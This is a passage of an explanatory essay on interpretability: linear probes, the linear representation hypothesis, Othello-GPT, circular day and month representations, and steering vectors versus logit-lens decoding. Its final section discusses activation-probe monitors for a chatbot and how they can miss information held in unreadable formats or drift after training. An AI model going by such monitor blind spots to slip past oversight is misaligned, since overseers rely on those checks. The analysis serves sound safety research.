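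| The next layer can read it | Kirsh's, with the next layer as the reader | Connections and operations that can extract it in one step | Missing connections, or a need for more steps |
| The network uses it | None, since any format will do | A change to this variable alone that alters the output as predicted | A change that has no effect, with no sign that other parts compensate |
| The information is absent or removed | None | A proof that no decoder could succeed | One decoder that works on new data |

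### What a linear probe can settle

A linear probe that works on new reviews shows that the information is present and that an outside observer can read the opinion with little computation, as the probe does. Both conclusions apply only to reviews like those in the test, since the probe may rely on a shortcut such as length.

The probe's success is some evidence that the next layer can read the opinion, but this also depends on the next layer's connections. A layer typically begins by computing weighted sums of its inputs, written W·h, where h is the list of activations and each row of the matrix W holds one set of weights. A probe with weights p computes the single sum p·h. The next layer is certain to have that sum available only if p is a weighted sum of the rows of W. For example, if the comparison unit *d* has a weight of zero in every row of W, the next layer can't read *d* even though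 a probe can.

Unlike most neuroscientists, someone who studies an artificial network can look up its weights and check. She may have to check layers beyond the next one, because each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, and a later layer can use information that the next one doesn't use.

If the probe fails, the next layer may still be able to read the variable, because some layers do more in one step than a weighted sum and a threshold. In Llama models, for example, some units pass one weighted sum through a smooth curve and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. If both sums are *a* − *b*, such a unit outputs 0 for the two "same" states and about 0.73 and 0.27 for the two "different" ones, so a single unit can separate states that no linear probe can.

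A probe can't show whether the network uses the opinion, much as Ritchie and colleagues argued about decoding from brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2021 studies of language models. One found that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. The other found that a probe's accuracy for a property doesn't necessarily track how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. A network can also use information that a linear probe misses, for instance by comparing *a* and *b* over two further layers.

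Absence is the hardest of the five claims to support. Suppose an engineer deletes the product unit *c* from the code with *a*, *b* and *c*. The remaining units *a* and *b* still fully determine the variable "same or different", and later layers can compute it from them. But the best logistic probe for the variable now does no better than guessing, so she might wrongly report that she has removed it. Methods that erase a concept from a language model run the same risk if they assume the model encodes it linearly.

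Claims that information is absent from a model are often false if taken literally. Sutter and colleagues proved that an untrained transformer using exact arithmetic almost certainly keeps different inputs distinct. Any property fixed by the input text is therefore still present in every layer of such a model, however many probes fail to find it. A report that information was removed would be more useful if it named the decoders that failed and stated how much data they had.

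Showing that a network has really lost information requires an argument about how the network works. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, imagines a network that receives two numbers, u and v, and keeps only u. If the two are unrelated, no decoder can recover v. Sun also points out that a probe can read u exactly, but if the two numbers swap places in the input, the new value of u is the old value of v, so nobody can work out the new state from the old one. A probe may therefore read a variable perfectly from a state that lacks the information needed to work out how that variable would change.

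### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers often justify linear probes by the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. The *strong* form of the hypothesis covers all of a network's features, and the *weak* form covers some of them. Lee and colleagues trace the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, which stated it. They count 16 papers using the phrase by the end of 2023, 149 more in 2024 and 447 more in 2025.

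Both forms leave open what it means for a feature to be a direction. In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues separated three meanings:

- *measurement*: a linear probe can read the feature
- *intervention*: adding a vector to the activations changes the feature
- *subspace*: pairs that differ only in the feature, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all differ along a shared direction.

The first two meanings fit together neatly in the last layer of a language model. There the model scores each possible next word by multiplying the activations h by a vector for that word, and then converts the scores into probabilities. It follows that

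log [ P(queen) / P(king) ] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

where u_queen and u_king are the vectors for the two words. Call their difference w. The weights w read how strongly the model favours "queen" over "king". Adding αv to h changes that reading by α(v·w), so adding a positive multiple of w itself always raises it. In earlier layers, one can still calculate how a vector will move a probe's reading, but its effect on the output depends on what the remaining layers do.

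The code with *a*, *b* and *c* shows that a code can satisfy one meaning without satisfying another. A probe with weights 1, 1 and −2 reads "same or different" perfectly, so the code satisfies the measurement version. Turning the state 000 into a "different" state requires adding (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), while doing the same to 111 requires adding (−1, 0, −1) or (0, −1, −1). No vector works for both states, and the four changes don't lie along one direction.

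Yet adding (0, 0, −0.5) to either "same" state raises the weighted sum *a* + *b* − 2*c* to 1. A reader that uses this sum will then output "different", even though no input could have produced that state, while a reader that compares *a* and *b* directly will still output "same". The code with *a* and *d* doesn't have these complications, because adding 1 to *d* turns either "same" state into a "different" one.

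Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form can't be tested as it stands, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature wasn't one of the "some". They propose that each claim should name the model, the place in the network, the feature, the data and the error it tolerates. It should also say whether it is about the *formation* of a representation, meaning that a linear function of the activations predicts the feature, or its *use*, meaning that changing the feature at that place changes the output accordingly. Under this proposal, there is no general answer to whether the hypothesis is true.

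Evidence supports many specific claims. Linear methods recover the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political perspective, among other features, from various language models. The relation between a country and its capital is linear in some models, but the relation between a company and its chief executive was not linear in GPT-J or OLMo 7B, the two models tested. Jack Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that linear relations tend to appear when the two names often occur together in the training data. The language models in Lee and colleagues' table of evidence date from 2024 or earlier, and a result for one model may not hold for another trained differently.

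The main proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one study of traits including truthfulness and sycophancy, it was clearest in the fifteenth of 28 layers. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem. Until someone solves it, claims based on a middle-layer probe have to rest on the probe's own test results.

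Structure can be present even when a linear probe fails to find it. In 2021, Jennifer White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones.

### Othello boards, onions and circles

Othello-GPT was trained only on the moves of Othello games, so any information about the board in its activations must come from those moves. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then decoded the board with linear probes by labelling the pieces "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

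The second result overturned the conclusion that the network encodes the board nonlinearly, because the board can be described by ownership as well as by colour. The first measurement still stands, since the linear probes for colour did perform badly. Ownership is also the more natural description for this task, because the rules treat the two colours alike and the legal moves depend on which pieces belong to the player to move.

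The results of a 2024 study by Róbert Csordás and colleagues are harder to explain by a poor choice of variable. They trained small *recurrent* networks to repeat sequences of symbols. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a state of fixed size. In the trained networks, each symbol had its own direction in the state, and the order of magnitude along that direction stored the symbol's position. Csordás and colleagues called these *onion* representations.

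Suppose, with invented numbers, that a symbol in first place adds 1 along its direction, a symbol in second place adds 0.1 and a symbol in third place adds 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then gives 1.01 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. A threshold of 0.5 along A's direction shows whether A came first. But no threshold shows whether A came second:

| Was A second? | Possible amounts along A's direction |
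|---|---|
| Yes | 0.1, 0.11, 1.1, 1.11 |
| No | 0, 0.01, 1, 1.01 |

If the sequences contain only A and B, adding B's direction to the probe doesn't help, because the two amounts always total 1.11. A reader can still recover the sequence in several steps, by repeatedly finding the largest contribution and subtracting it. Under the linear definition, the first symbol is explicit and the second is implicit, although the state stores both in the same way.

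These were small networks on an artificial task. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable in a nonlinear form, but that such models do have features that no single direction can capture. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another.

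Lee and colleagues list the circles as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, while Geiger and colleagues call them multi-dimensional but linear. Both descriptions are defensible, because the circle passes some linear tests and fails others. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, a straight line can cut off any one day from the other six, so a linear probe on the plane of the circle can identify each day. It can also separate the weekend from the working week, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because Tuesday and Thursday lie between them.

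Intervening on the circle is harder than reading it. Moving forward by a day means rotating by about 51 degrees, so the vector that must be added depends on the starting day. The vector from Monday to Tuesday points in almost the opposite direction to the vector from Thursday to Friday. The circle therefore satisfies the measurement version for single days, but no fixed vector represents "one day later".

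Later studies found other curved arrangements. In 2025, researchers described spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and for the elements of the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. Sun examined how activations in vision networks change as an object's hue goes once around the colour wheel. Components that complete one or two cycles per trip around the wheel accounted for between 84% and 88% of the variation, and objects of different shapes shared nearly the same planes of rotation. Sun used this structure to build a small add-on in which a given change of hue is a fixed rotation. Its median error in estimating the hue of unfamiliar shapes was 3.4 degrees. A curved format can therefore be easy to use for a reader that applies rotation instead of addition.

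### Steering without decoding

If a feature were simply a direction, a decoder that reads it and a vector that changes it should either both work or both fail. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared decoders and vectors on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's first letter, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf made each vector, called a *function vector*, by averaging a model's activations over 15 prompts with worked examples of the task and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without them. Adding the vector to the activations for a prompt without examples can make the model do the task.

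The main decoder was the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. It counted as successful if, at the best layer, the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 10% of examples. Steering also had to exceed 10% accuracy. In the 72 combinations of task and model, the results were:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
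|---|---|---|
| Lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't read the answer | 10 | 1 |

The most striking case was naming capitals with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where steering reached 88% and the lens 5.6%. When Nadaf put the steering vectors themselves through the output step, they mostly gave incoherent lists of tokens rather than answers, even for tasks where steering was over 90% accurate. This is good evidence that the vectors act as instructions that later layers carry out. But then the comparison involves two variables, because the steering vector specifies the task, while the lens is used to read out the answer. Before the model has any indication of the task, there may be no reason to expect the answer to be easy to read from its activations.

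The study also doesn't show that linear probes would fail. The lens has fixed weights, and Nadaf's correction for differences between layers only rescaled and shifted each unit. Nadaf then tried a two-layer nonlinear probe, which found the answer in five of the ten cases when tested on new inputs and compared with a control task. A newly fitted linear probe might have found it in some of those cases too.

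Three of the five cases in which every decoder failed concern the colours of objects. There are so few common colours that a probe can usually get the right one into its top ten without using the activations. Across the six models, control probes trained on shuffled colours scored between 88% and 99%, so the real probes had almost no room to do better. Nadaf used this control and correctly avoided declaring colour decodable, but because the control scores were so high, these three cases can't show that colour isn't decodable either.

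Differences in scoring may explain part of the remaining gap. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens the model produced, while the lens had to identify the start of the answer as the next token.

Successful steering is also weak evidence about which direction the model itself uses. For small changes, adding αv to the activations changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J records how each score responds to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v in this approximation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify one vector as the model's representation of, say, politeness.

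Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B by adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors. Classifiers then rated how strongly the output showed each trait. The ratings shifted by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 they treat as negligible. They also compared two sentiment vectors for Llama produced by different methods. The vectors were about 123 degrees apart, yet the ratings differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Because this compares two steered outputs, the small difference could mean that both vectors worked or that neither did much. The algebra is more convincing than this experiment. In a code with an extra unit that nothing reads, adding 1 to *d* has the same effect whatever one adds to the extra unit.

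### From use to representation

Reading and steering together still do not establish representation in the sense many philosophers mean. Geiger and colleagues summarise three criteria that their co-author Jacqueline Harding discussed in 2023. A state represents a property in a given task if it carries *information* about the property, the system *uses* that information to do the task, and the state could *misrepresent* the property. None of the criteria requires a particular format, so a network can represent a variable that no simple decoder can read.

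Misrepresentation is the least familiar requirement. Suppose a faulty version of *d* correctly switches on when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, but stays off when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. In the second case, a lever connected to *d* stays still when it should move, and *d* could be said to have misrepresented the two units as being the same. But the faulty unit perfectly tracks whether *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, and under that description it works correctly.

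Geiger and colleagues recognise this difficulty for neural networks. An algorithm that includes the network's errors will always fit the network better than the simple algorithm it seems to follow. They suggest two reasons for preferring the simple one anyway, both of which rely on more than the activations to determine what counts as a mistake. The simple algorithm may give better predictions in general, or the larger system may treat the odd responses as errors and tend to correct them.

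Showing use is also complicated, because a change in behaviour after an intervention may not reveal what the altered part does. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted their song at once, but the song recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbed other circuits that normally receive the region's signals, so the immediate effect exaggerated its role. In language models, an intervention can instead understate a part's role. When an investigator disables an *attention head*, a component that moves information between words, later components sometimes partly compensate.

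Hu and colleagues therefore propose a set of questions for reasoning from such results to a mechanism. The first are how far a finding depends on the way it was measured, and whether neurons, directions or whole circuits are the right things to study. The next are whether the network uses the information, what each part contributes, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same across training runs or tasks. An answer to a later question can lead investigators to revisit an earlier one. For example, the individual features that one popular method extracts from a network can change from one run to the next while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same, so the subspaces may be the better thing to study.

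Experiments on mice show one way to test how parts depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both halves of its premotor cortex show preparatory activity. If experimenters briefly silence one half, its activity is disrupted but soon recovers. If they silence both, the activity doesn't recover by the end of the delay before the movement. The two halves therefore back each other up. An experimenter who silenced only one could easily have concluded that it didn't matter.

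The proposal helps in choosing the next experiment, but it still requires an assumption about encoding. Its usual test of whether a system uses a piece of information is to remove or change that information and observe the effect. To do that, an investigator has to know where the information is and in what format, and the engineer who deleted *c* was wrong about both.

### Monitoring and exploration

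Requiring proof that a network uses a piece of information may seem too strict for people who only want to monitor or explore the network. For example, a company might train a probe to detect from a chatbot's activations when a user is asking for help with a crime. If the probe is accurate on new conversations, it works as an alarm whether or not the chatbot's later layers use the same signal. Exploration would also suffer if researchers couldn't report that a layer contains a variable until they had shown what the variable does. This objection fits Baker and colleagues' view that different projects need different concepts of representation.

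The objection is right that such projects can succeed without a claim about use. The company needs only the claim that an outside observer can read the variable with little computation, and an explorer may need only the claim that the information is present. But an alarm also has to work in conditions that its designers didn't test, including after further training. If the chatbot's behaviour doesn't depend on the signal, training can change the behaviour without changing the signal. Evidence of use makes this less likely, although the network could still develop another way to produce the same behaviour. Testing the alarm again after each change to the chatbot gives more direct evidence and may take less work than finding the mechanism.

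Nadaf's results show how much a monitor's success can vary between models. After steering, the lens could read 91.8% of object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, up from 1.2%, so a monitor based on the lens would have detected the change. For capitals in the base Llama model, the lens never read more than 7.8% of the answers, even though steering worked.

The company's probe also provides stronger evidence when it responds than when it doesn't. A response means the probe has found a pattern that went with criminal requests in its tests. If it doesn't respond, the chatbot may still hold the same information in a format that the probe can't read. Concluding that the request is harmless would require establishing that the information is absent, which a linear probe can't do.
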